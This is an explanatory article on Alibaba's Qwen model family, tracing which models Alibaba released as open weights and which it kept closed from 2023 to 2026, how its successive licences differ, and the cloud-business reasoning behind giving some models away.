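# Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and its mostly closed Max flagships

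## Which Qwen models Alibaba opened and which it kept closed, 2023 to 2026

Qwen is a family of AI models from Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing division of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba Group. It began in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen. Most Qwen models are language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They take text as input, and many newer versions also accept images, audio or video.

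Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. "Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source", because developers usually keep the training data and code private, and the licence may restrict how people use the weights. The developer of a closed model also keeps the weights private. Customers use the model through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers, usually for a fee per token.

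Many of the larger Qwen models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Their size is therefore described by both total and active parameters. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes. According to Qwen's technical description, each expert layer in Qwen3.8-Max has 512 experts and uses eleven at a time, so only about 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters are active for any one token. Alibaba often puts both numbers in a model's name, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active.

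"Max" is Alibaba's name for the largest and most capable model of a generation. The main releases up to early December 2026 were as follows.

| Date | Model | Weights published? | Parameters (active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Tongyi Qianwen beta | No | – |
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | Yes | 7B |
| Late 2023 | Qwen-72B | Yes | 72B |
| June 2024 | Qwen2 | Yes | 0.5B to 72B |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Yes | 0.5B to 72B |
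| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-Plus, Qwen2.5-Turbo | No | – |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | No | – |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Yes | 0.6B to 235B (22B) |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | No | over 1T |
| February to March 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Yes | 0.8B to 397B (17B) |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | No | – |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6 | Yes | 27B; 35B (3B) |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | No | – |
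| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, without some features | 2.4T (95B) |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | No | 2.4T (71B) |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Yes | 35B (3B) |

### Open and closed side by side, 2023 to 2025

Alibaba started with a closed product, an April 2023 beta that gave people access to Tongyi Qianwen but not to its weights. In August it released its first model weights, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-7B. In September, after Chinese regulators had cleared Tongyi Qianwen, Alibaba opened the service to the general public. Late in the year it released the weights of Qwen-72B, which is ten times the size of Qwen-7B.

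Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024 in five sizes, all downloadable. That September, it published more than 100 open-weight Qwen2.5 models at once, counting every size and specialised variant. It also sold two Qwen2.5 versions, Plus and Turbo, that ran only on its own servers. On 29 January 2025, it released Qwen2.5-Max, also without weights.

Alibaba released Qwen3 in eight sizes in April 2025 and published the weights of every one. Qwen3-Max followed five months later. Outside developers could build on it through Alibaba's API, and the launch post by Qwen (2025) includes sample code for doing so. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Qwen3-Max has the same architecture as the April models, scaled up to over a trillion parameters. Alibaba also trained both on roughly the same amount of text, about 36 trillion tokens. Judging by the public figures, the closed model differed from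 the open ones mainly in size. Qwen3-Max is more than four times as large as Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest downloadable Qwen3 model. Its later training may also have differed, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

Alibaba's closed flagships began at least eight months before Qwen3-Max, the model from which some press accounts date them. Qwen2.5-Max was already closed, and Alibaba reported a 30 percent gain in training efficiency for Qwen3-Max over it. Alibaba was selling an earlier closed Max model, the vision model Qwen-VL-Max, in 2024.

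### How far Alibaba "shifted" in 2026

Alibaba opened Qwen3.5 in stages, starting with a 397-billion-parameter model on 16 February 2026 and releasing the smallest ones on 2 March, according to Qwen's release list on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It kept a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, closed.

Closed and open releases then alternated within weeks. Product Hunt's *Qwen3* page lists the closed Qwen3.6-Plus on 3 April, the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 17 April, the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on 22 April and the open Qwen3.6-27B on 23 April. Its dates for the two open models are one day later than Qwen's own. Qwen described the Max preview as still under active development and reported top scores for it on six coding benchmarks. The closed Qwen3.7-Max followed on 21 May.

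*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes that launch as part of a "shift from open to closed models". The phrase fits the spring of 2026 fairly well. Alibaba had published the weights of its earlier Omni models, which handle speech and video as well as text, in March and September 2025, but it did not publish those of Qwen3.5-Omni. The size of the largest open model fell from 397 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 to 35 billion in Qwen3.6. Qwen3.7 had no open models, and the GitHub list has no entries between 22 April and 12 August.

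"Shift" is a misleading description of the whole period, though, because it suggests that Alibaba started as an open developer and later closed up. Its first Qwen product was closed, and it released its first weights four months later. It has offered both kinds of model ever since. The size of its best open model has moved both up and down, and the largest move towards openness came directly after Qwen3.7.

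### What the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max leaves out

Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week. It released them on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from DeepLearning.AI, this was the first Max-tier model with downloadable weights.

Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba opened in August, was also much stronger than Qwen3.7-Max, which it had kept closed in May. Qwen reports that the newer model scored 67.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 60.6 for the older one, and 56.6 against 21.6 on DeepSWE, another coding test. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the American models in the same comparison, which scored 80.0 and 70.0, but it was still near the front of the field.

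The downloadable model differs from the hosted one, however. In the model card, the documentation published with the weights, Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max as the official version built on Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B "with more features".

| | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (download) | Qwen3.8-Max (hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | No | Yes |
| Non-thinking mode | No | Yes |
| Default context length | 262,144 tokens | 1 million tokens |
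| Official built-in tools | No | Yes |

Users can extend the downloadable model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, to about 1.01 million tokens, so that difference is mostly one of set-up. Those with the skills to run a model of this size can probably also connect their own tools. The lack of a non-thinking mode matters more, because the downloadable model writes out its reasoning before every answer. Users can lower the reasoning effort but cannot turn reasoning off, so even a trivial question uses extra tokens.

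Image input is the largest loss, since the downloadable model accepts only text. Alibaba had promoted the hosted version's vision abilities, advertising its second place in Vision Arena, a public ranking of models that work with images, and describing how it rebuilt a website from a single screenshot. Two days after releasing the Max weights, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, a far smaller model with both image input and a non-thinking mode, so it was evidently willing to release those features, but not with its largest model.

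Qwen3.8-Max's size also limits who can use the download. At one byte per parameter, its 2.4 trillion parameters take up about 2.4 terabytes, and a server needs all of them available even though it uses only a small part for each token. For most people, the only practical way to use the model is through a service hosted by Alibaba or another provider.

In September Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-0902, an update to the hosted model with further training for coding and office work. The technology news site TechNode reported that it was available through Alibaba's Qwen services and API, and did not mention new weights. API customers can receive such upgrades automatically, but people who run the August download do not.

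### Qwen4-Max and the smaller Qwen4 model

Alibaba began a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and made it generally available on 16 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The model is available through the API and in Alibaba's apps. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that Alibaba had not made the model open-weight but had promised smaller versions soon.

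Qwen4-Max has the same 2.4 trillion parameters as its predecessor, but only 71 billion are active for each token, a quarter fewer than before. Park's (2026) *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, which summarizes Qwen's launch post for Korean programmers, describes the design changes. Three of every four layers compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state, and the fourth selects the relevant blocks of that text and attends only to those. Alibaba also widened the path that carries information between layers into four parallel branches. A lookup table for short sequences of tokens adds another 328 billion parameters, on top of the 2.4 trillion, with very little extra computation. Alibaba has therefore disclosed a fair amount about how Qwen4-Max works, but it has not published detailed formulas or the weights that others would need to run the model.

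According to Alibaba, the changes cut the average cost of a task on Work360, its internal test of office work, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. The savings came partly from lower prices and partly from the model using fewer tokens. By Park's count, Qwen4-Max came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in the launch post, while Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12.

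Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights and charges API customers $1.50 for every million tokens they send and $4.50 for every million they get back, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). The article's summary contrasts the model with "earlier Qwen flagships", which suggests that Alibaba usually opened them. Several earlier flagships were open if the term means the largest open model of each generation, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B. But the only Max model Alibaba opened was Qwen3.8-Max, released three months before Qwen4-Max. It had kept every earlier Max model closed.

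Alibaba could still publish the weights for Qwen4-Max later, as it did for Qwen3.8-Max in August, nine days after that model's launch. But it had announced that release in advance. Park found no mention of weights for Qwen4-Max in the launch post, only a promise to open-source smaller models of the same generation, with no sizes or dates. On 17 November, Qwen's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, had no Qwen4 models.

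Qwen released the first of the smaller models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. The model has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, plus a lookup table for token sequences like the one in Qwen4-Max, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Hugging Face counts 57 billion parameters in all, presumably because it includes additions such as this table.

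This small model has much of what Alibaba removed from the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max. It accepts images and video, takes in over a million tokens without any extension, and lets users turn its reasoning off. A compressed version runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Qwen4-Max is nearly seventy times as large, and by 5 December Alibaba had published no Qwen4 weights close to that size.

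## What the Qwen licences permit

Alibaba has released Qwen weights under several licences since 2023, and these differ in what they lawfully allow people to do with the weights. The differences matter a lot to companies with very large audiences, firms that host models for others, and developers who train one model on another's output, but they hardly affect someone experimenting at home.

### The Tongyi Qianwen licence of 2023

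Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), dated 3 August, came with the first Qwen weights. It lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide without royalties, including for commercial purposes. However, a company whose product or service has more than 100 million monthly active users must request a licence from Alibaba, and it has no right to use the model until Alibaba expressly agrees. The agreement sets no price for this permission and does not oblige Alibaba to grant it. Few products have that many users, so the clause affects almost no businesses, but it lets Alibaba refuse permission to the largest internet companies, some of which compete with it.

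Anyone who distributes a copy of a Qwen model must include the licence agreement, mark the files they changed and keep a short notice crediting Alibaba Cloud. These duties apply only to distributing the files, so a company that just runs a chatbot on Qwen does not have to tell its users which model it uses. People own the modifications they make and may add their own terms to them.

The limit on training other models is much broader because it has no size threshold. No user may use the model or its output to improve any large language model except Qwen and models derived from it. Developers often train models on another model's output because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. Under the 2023 licence, a university lab could have Qwen write 10,000 worked maths solutions and use them to train a modified Qwen, but not to train Meta's Llama.

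Several other clauses favour Alibaba. A user who sues anyone on the grounds that Qwen or its output infringes the user's intellectual property loses the licence on the day the lawsuit begins. A newspaper that used Qwen, for example, would lose the right to do so if it sued Alibaba for training on its articles. If a user breaches the agreement, Alibaba may end it, and the user must then delete the model. Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, have exclusive jurisdiction. This may put off foreign companies, even those that will never have 100 million users.

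### The research licences

Alibaba put some models under stricter terms. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen Research License Agreement* (2023), dated 30 November, permits only non-commercial use, which it defines as research or evaluation. Any use it does not expressly allow requires a separate licence, so a hobbyist would probably need one even to run a free public chatbot. A company may test the model but needs Alibaba's permission before building it into a product. The ban on improving other language models also applies, even to academics.

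In September 2024, Qwen (2024) used an updated research licence for Qwen2.5-3B. The restrictions in such licences also apply to derivative models, which people make by further training or altering published weights, and developers can easily overlook them. In *Model license*, the Hugging Face user Nekuromento pointed out that the group MadeAgents had published a derivative of a Qwen model under CC BY 4.0, which permits commercial use, although the original was under the non-commercial Qwen licence. MadeAgents agreed and corrected the licence. Anyone who had put the derivative into a product because of the CC BY 4.0 label would probably have breached the Qwen licence without knowing it.

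### What changed in the Qwen licence of 2024

Alibaba rewrote its main custom licence for Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), dated 19 September, keeps the threshold of 100 million users, the lawsuit clause and the Hangzhou courts. The main change is that developers may now use Qwen's output to train any AI model. If they distribute that model or make it available to others, they must prominently display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation.

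The university lab could therefore train Llama on its maths solutions, and would need the label only if it released the result. The new clause is slightly stricter for people who modify Qwen itself, because the 2023 licence required only the notice file from them. Overall, though, the new terms are clearly looser. Alibaba got some publicity in exchange for a ban it would have struggled to enforce, since it is hard to prove which model wrote a given training text.

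### What Apache 2.0 grants

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the licensed work, including commercially. It sets no user or revenue thresholds and does not limit what people do with a model's output. Anyone who passes on copies must include the licence, mark changed files and keep existing copyright and attribution notices. They may sell a modified version under their own terms.

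Apache 2.0 also gives users a licence to any of the developer's patents that they would necessarily infringe by using the work as released. This prevents a developer from allowing people to copy a model and then suing them for using a patented technique inside it. A user who sues someone for patent infringement over the same work loses the patent licence but keeps the permission to copy and modify. Only patent suits have this effect, so the newspaper in the earlier example could sue Alibaba for copyright infringement and keep using an Apache-licensed Qwen model.

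The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable. Alibaba could put its next model under stricter terms and remove the old ones from Hugging Face, but it could not withdraw the permission from people who already had copies. They could pass those copies on under the same terms, so a released model remains free for as long as somebody keeps a copy. However, Alibaba has no duty to update it, and a model that nobody improves soon falls behind newer ones, so its commercial value may last only a year or two.

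### The move to Apache 2.0

Alibaba changed its licences in steps, and the largest model of each generation was among the last to change.

| Generation | Under Apache 2.0 | Under other licences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (2023) | None | 7B and 72B: Tongyi Qianwen licence |
| Qwen2 (2024) | All sizes but 72B | 72B: Tongyi Qianwen licence |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | All sizes but 3B and 72B | 3B: research licence; 72B: Qwen licence |
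| Qwen3 (2025) | All open models | None |
| Qwen3.8 (2026) | 27B | 2.4T: Qwen3.8-Max licence |

In its June 2024 launch post for Qwen2, the Qwen team said that more openness could speed up application development and commercial use of Qwen2 around the world. This is a plausible reason, since a company's lawyers can approve a familiar standard licence much faster than a custom one. But it would also apply to the 72-billion-parameter model, which the team left under the 2023 licence, including the ban on training other models. Alibaba seems to have wanted wide adoption of its smaller models while keeping some control over who used its best one.

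Other Chinese developers made similar changes. In *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, a survey of open-weight models, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace the spread of standard licences in 2025 to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model under the equally permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek's example may help explain why Alibaba dropped the remaining exceptions with Qwen3, three months after R1, but it cannot explain Alibaba's first step, which came seven months before R1. In *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reviewed the Chinese models released in July 2025, and all the Qwen models among them were under Apache 2.0.

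### Why open weights are not the same as open source

Some downloadable Qwen models are not "open source" under the most widely used definition, although many people use the term for all of them. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains this definition, requires a licence to apply equally to all people and all fields of activity. Apache 2.0 meets this requirement. The 2023 and 2024 licences do not, because they set different terms for companies with very large audiences, and neither do the research licences, because they exclude business use.

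A licence for the weights covers only part of what goes into a model. The OSAI Index rates the openness of AI systems, and its criteria include whether approved licences cover the data sources and training code. It lists Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B as an Apache 2.0 model, but that listing alone does not show whether the data and code are covered. Alibaba publishes little about its data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosure of which products supply user data for training. Alibaba's privacy policy for Qwen Chat allows it to use "de-identified user content" to improve its models, but the company does not disclose which other products contribute. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data and methods of Qwen3.8-Max as undisclosed.

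"Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate term even for the Apache-licensed models. People cannot rebuild these models from scratch, or check whether the training data included copyrighted books or the answers to the tests Alibaba reports scores for.

### The Qwen3.8-Max licence

Alibaba returned to a custom licence for the Qwen3.8-Max weights in August 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the terms as similar to the MIT licence, with two added conditions. Uses with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue require attribution, and some businesses need a separate licence from Alibaba once their revenue passes $50 million a year.

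eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) gives more detail on the second condition. It applies to businesses that offer a "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" and have aggregate revenue above $50 million in any consecutive twelve months. Internal use is exempt, as are certain single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity. Because the period can start in any month, a firm that earned $40 million in one calendar year and $45 million in the next could still cross the line, if its best twelve months ran from July to June.

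Model-as-a-service means selling access to hosted models, usually for a fee based on use. According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), the licence defines it broadly, as giving third parties access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning (training it further) while the provider keeps control over inputs or parameters. Forkast also notes that the licence contains no explicit geographic restrictions, despite speculation that it would include them.

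The published accounts agree on the $50 million figure, which Vercel, a company that offers hosting to developers, also gives its customers. They differ on two points that could matter to a business near the line:

- **Which assistants count.** *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* refers to coding assistants, whereas eWeek and Forkast refer to AI work assistants, a term that would also seem to cover tools for writing reports or preparing spreadsheets.
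- **Whose revenue counts.** eWeek and Forkast refer to the aggregate revenue of the business. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* can be read as counting only the revenue of the product built on Qwen. On the first reading, a large cloud company would need a licence even if it earned almost nothing from Qwen.

Qwen refers users to the licence file released with the weights, and a company close to a threshold should rely on the exact wording in that file.

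Alibaba's conditions have a precedent in the 2025 licence for Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. That licence, which Willison quotes, sets the same two thresholds for attribution and requires large users to display the model's name in their product. Moonshot's 2026 licence for Kimi K3 adds a separate agreement for model-as-a-service businesses, starting at $20 million a year, so Alibaba's limit is more generous. Brand and Lambert see a wider trend, with leading Chinese developers adding restrictions in 2026 while Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0.

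### The reported plan to share revenue

On 7 August 2026, five days before the weights came out, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned with its next open-weight model. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) added that negotiations were continuing and Alibaba had not settled the percentage. Companies that ran Qwen in their own data centres generally paid Alibaba nothing at the time, so the plan would have brought in money from uses outside its cloud.

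The accounts of the published Qwen3.8-Max licence describe only a duty to obtain a separate licence, and none mentions a percentage or any other fee. Alibaba may well ask for a share of revenue when it negotiates those separate licences, which would fit the Reuters report, but the terms of any such deals are not public. It is therefore wrong to call the published licence itself a revenue-sharing agreement.

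### How the licences would treat three companies

What the licences permit depends heavily on the kind of business, as three invented companies illustrate. Larch is a start-up that runs Qwen on its own servers to sort customer emails. Pomelo is a photo-sharing app with 150 million monthly users that uses Qwen to suggest captions. Harbour is a hosting firm that earns $60 million a year by selling access to open-weight models.

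| | Tongyi Qianwen licence (2023) | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-Max licence (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Free to use, but may not train other language models on the output | Free to use | Free to use |
| Pomelo | Needs Alibaba's permission | Free to use | Free to use with attribution |
| Harbour | Free to use while its service has at most 100 million monthly users | Free to use | Needs a separate licence |

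Larch faces little risk under any of the three licences. It uses the model internally, so the $50 million condition would not affect it even if it grew. If it started selling its email tool to other companies, it would have to check whether the tool counted as an AI work assistant, but only once its revenue approached the threshold.

For Pomelo, the 2026 licence is easier than the 2023 one. Under the old terms, it had to ask Alibaba for permission, and Alibaba could refuse. Renting Qwen from Harbour probably would not have avoided this, because the clause covers anyone who uses the model commercially in a product of that size. Under the Qwen3.8-Max licence, Pomelo only has to give credit if its caption tool falls outside the work assistant category, as it probably does.

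Harbour, by contrast, would face tighter limits under the 2026 licence than under the 2023 one. The 2023 licence has no revenue test, so Harbour could sell access to Qwen without asking Alibaba, although it is unclear whether users of its customers' apps would count towards the 100 million-user limit. The 2026 licence is aimed at firms like Harbour. Harbour's revenue of about $5 million a month is far below the $20 million a month that triggers the attribution requirement, but it exceeds the yearly limit for hosting businesses. Harbour would have to reach a deal with Alibaba, which also sells access to the model, or offer its customers only the smaller Qwen models under Apache 2.0.

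## Why Alibaba gives some models away and sells others

In April 2026, the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* reported that Alibaba's cloud division earned most of its AI-related revenue by renting out GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. An open-weight Qwen model earns nothing by itself, but people need computers to run it, and Alibaba hopes they will rent them from its cloud. A closed Max model earns money directly, because customers pay Alibaba for every token.

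### How free weights can bring in cloud revenue

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has made two different arguments for open models. One, which he made at a conference in Singapore in March 2025, is that they let small businesses and individuals build applications that nobody has yet imagined (Alibaba, 2025). This argument about public benefit applies to large models as much as to small ones, so it does not explain why Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-Max without weights six weeks earlier.

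In Dubai in February 2026, Tsai said Alibaba was making money because people were "training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure", according to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). He argued that companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones, while companies like Alibaba and Google can give a model away and sell the cloud services around it.

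Suppose a clothing retailer wants software that answers customers' questions. The process could go like this:

1. The retailer's developers download a small Qwen model and try it out, without a contract or a budget.
2. They train it further on the retailer's past conversations with customers, renting GPUs from Alibaba Cloud for a few days.
3. They put the software into service. It now needs GPUs around the clock, as well as storage and databases, so the retailer pays Alibaba every month.
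4. They send the hardest questions to the closed Max model through the API and pay for each token.

The fees in the last step can be modest. At launch, overseas customers paid $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026). If the retailer sent 500 million tokens a month and received 100 million back, it would pay $1,600 a month.

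Chief executive Eddie Wu said on an earnings call in August 2026 that a thriving ecosystem of open models creates more demand for Alibaba's cloud, in a "virtuous cycle" (StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*). Alibaba has a lot of hardware to pay for. In early 2025 it announced plans to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and it had spent half of that by June 2026. Management told analysts that AI equipment takes about three years to pay for itself.

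Alibaba probably did not plan all of this in advance. In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Tsai said that the layers of the company's AI business (its language model, cloud infrastructure and consumer app) had grown from the bottom up, with "no grand design". Each part got more money once it had succeeded on its own.

### Where the money leaks out

A downloaded model doesn't have to run on Alibaba's cloud. The retailer could carry out the second and third steps on its own machines or on Amazon's, and Alibaba would receive nothing. Larch, the invented start-up that sorts emails on its own servers, also pays Alibaba nothing.

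Harbour, the hypothetical hosting firm, is a more serious problem for Alibaba. It sells access to Qwen in direct competition with Alibaba, and because it did not pay to train the model, it can charge little more than the cost of computing. Alibaba then has to match those prices or lose customers for its own model.

Alibaba's technical progress can increase the cloud business it loses by giving models away. A small model that runs well on a consumer graphics card attracts developers partly because they do not need to rent a GPU. Many people also get models from intermediaries, who compress or adapt the originals and publish the results. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of all downloads on its site rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025.

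Alibaba also makes money from other companies' open models. Its cloud sells access to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 and runs it on Alibaba's own chips. According to StatementDog's summary, management said that Qwen brings in most of the revenue from hosted models, but that other developers' models contribute a fair amount at similar margins. Alibaba could therefore make money from open models without training any. But Wu argues that having strong models of its own helps Alibaba get better prices for its computing power.

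### What a closed Max adds

Closing a model stops the leaks, because only Alibaba can then host it. Fewer developers try a closed model, but for a very large model that loss is small, since few of them could run it anyway. The organisations best able to use the weights are large companies and hosting firms like Harbour, the customers and competitors from whom Alibaba has most to lose. This is probably the main reason Alibaba has usually opened its small models and closed its largest, though I infer this from the economics, and neither Tsai nor Wu says it explicitly in these statements.

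A closed model can also give Alibaba's own apps an advantage, because a rival shopping app cannot download it. On the November 2025 earnings call, Wu cited Qwen3-Max's abilities when he explained why Alibaba was pursuing consumers as well as businesses, according to Longport's *Alibaba conference call*.

Usage fees are still a small business. In August 2026, Wu put the annualized revenue of Alibaba's model and application services at more than 16 billion yuan, about 8 percent of the whole cloud division's annualized June-quarter revenue. Management aimed to nearly double that figure to 30 billion yuan by the end of the year.

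It is less clear how profitable these fees are. In April the Financial Times described model-as-a-service as a low-margin business because of intense competition, whereas in August Alibaba's management called it a higher-margin one. A shortage of computing power may have raised prices in between, or management may have been describing the business favorably.

### What DeepSeek can and cannot explain

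Alibaba began moving to Apache 2.0 seven months before DeepSeek released R1, the open-weight model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. R1 therefore cannot be the whole reason for Alibaba's openness, though people sometimes credit DeepSeek for it.

Alibaba also released Qwen2.5-Max as a closed model only days after DeepSeek's success, but it must already have been preparing the launch and had little time to rethink it. Qwen3-Max is better evidence of how Alibaba responded to DeepSeek, because it came out eight months after R1. Alibaba had had plenty of time to react by then, and it still did not release the weights.

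DeepSeek's example is much more likely to have influenced the Qwen3 release of April 2025, which was fully Apache-licensed. Three months was ample time to respond, because a company can change a licence in a day even if the model took months to train. DeepSeek had also just shown that a permissive licence on a top model could win a Chinese company users all over the world. Its example probably contributed to Alibaba's decision to drop its custom licences for that generation.

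*Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) connects even the August 2026 release of Qwen3.8-Max with the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. This is reasonable as background, but DeepSeek's R1 was a year and a half old by then, and Alibaba had launched several closed Max models in the meantime, so the deciding factor must have been more recent.

### What the download figures show

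News reports differ on the period covered by Alibaba's best-known adoption figure, 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives it as the total for six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, and eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* both give it as the cumulative total across all platforms.

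The figure is almost certainly cumulative. Wu said "to date" when he gave it to analysts, and other download counts fit a running total. Alibaba had reported just over 1 billion downloads in February 2026, and Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion on its site in the first seven months of the year. Another 3 billion in six months would have taken the total past 4 billion.

By Hugging Face's own count, Google's models had 418 million downloads over the same seven months and Meta's had 227 million, so Qwen had about five times as many as Google and nine times as many as Meta. However, a download is only a request for a model's files, and many requests are automatic. A company whose servers fetch the model each time they restart can add thousands of downloads without adding any users.

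Counts of derivative models vary even more. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counts 151,448 on its site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. Other platforms may account for some of the gap, but the two must also count differently, because Alibaba had already claimed more than 180,000 derivatives on Hugging Face alone in October 2025, more than Hugging Face counted nine months later. Even on the lower figure, Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined.

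These figures show that developers like building on Qwen, but not that they pay Alibaba. In early August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, came from Chinese companies. The Zhang article that reports this ranking names seven of the companies, and Alibaba is not among them. OpenRouter is only one sales channel, and many customers presumably buy directly from Alibaba. Still, Qwen's lead in downloads does not seem to carry over fully to hosted use.

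### Why cloud growth does not settle the question

Alibaba's cloud revenue has grown faster and faster. The figures below come from Alibaba's February 2026 article about Tsai, Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). The 2026 figures include Alibaba's chip business, so they are not exactly comparable with the 2025 figure.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Max model launched |
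|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | – | 34% | Qwen3-Max (closed) |
| April to June 2026 | 48.4 billion yuan | 45% | Qwen3.7-Max (closed) |
| July to September 2026 | 61.0 billion yuan | 53% | Qwen3.8-Max (open) |

Growth had already sped up in the spring of 2026, when Alibaba was opening less than usual, so the last row is weak evidence that opening Qwen3.8-Max paid off. The spring growth doesn't prove that openness is useless either, because a developer who downloads a free model may take a year or more to become a paying customer.

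Alibaba cannot meet the demand it already has, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Wu said in August that demand for computing power would continue to exceed supply, and management expected the industry's shortage to last until at least 2030. When a cloud company can rent out nearly every GPU it owns, more interest in its models adds little revenue in the short run, except perhaps by letting it charge more. Growth then depends mainly on how quickly it can add computing capacity. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75 percent in the June quarter, to 67.7 billion yuan.

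Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba attributes the growth mostly to customers adopting AI-related products. These products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter. But they include GPUs that customers may use to run Kimi or their own models, and the reported totals do not separate the revenue that Qwen attracted. To show that open weights pay off, Alibaba would need to publish something like the share of new cloud customers who had first used a downloaded Qwen model.

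Cloud profits also leave out most of the cost of making the models. In the June quarter, the cloud segment earned 5.6 billion yuan by Alibaba's preferred measure of operating profit, while the segment that contains the model labs and the Qwen app lost 13.9 billion yuan. Some of that loss came from running and marketing the app, so open models account for only part of it, but the loss helps explain why some managers wanted Qwen to earn more.

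### The dispute of spring 2026

Lin Junyang, technical lead of the Qwen team and one of the strongest supporters of its open releases, left Alibaba in March 2026. Hui Binyuan, a coding researcher, left too. The Financial Times reported that the departures followed internal disagreements over strategy, and that Zhou Jingren, previously chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, had taken over.

In the same month, Wu announced the Alibaba Token Hub, a unit that combined the team training the models with the teams selling products to businesses and consumers. Its purpose was to turn models into revenue faster. Wu also took charge of a new committee on AI strategy.

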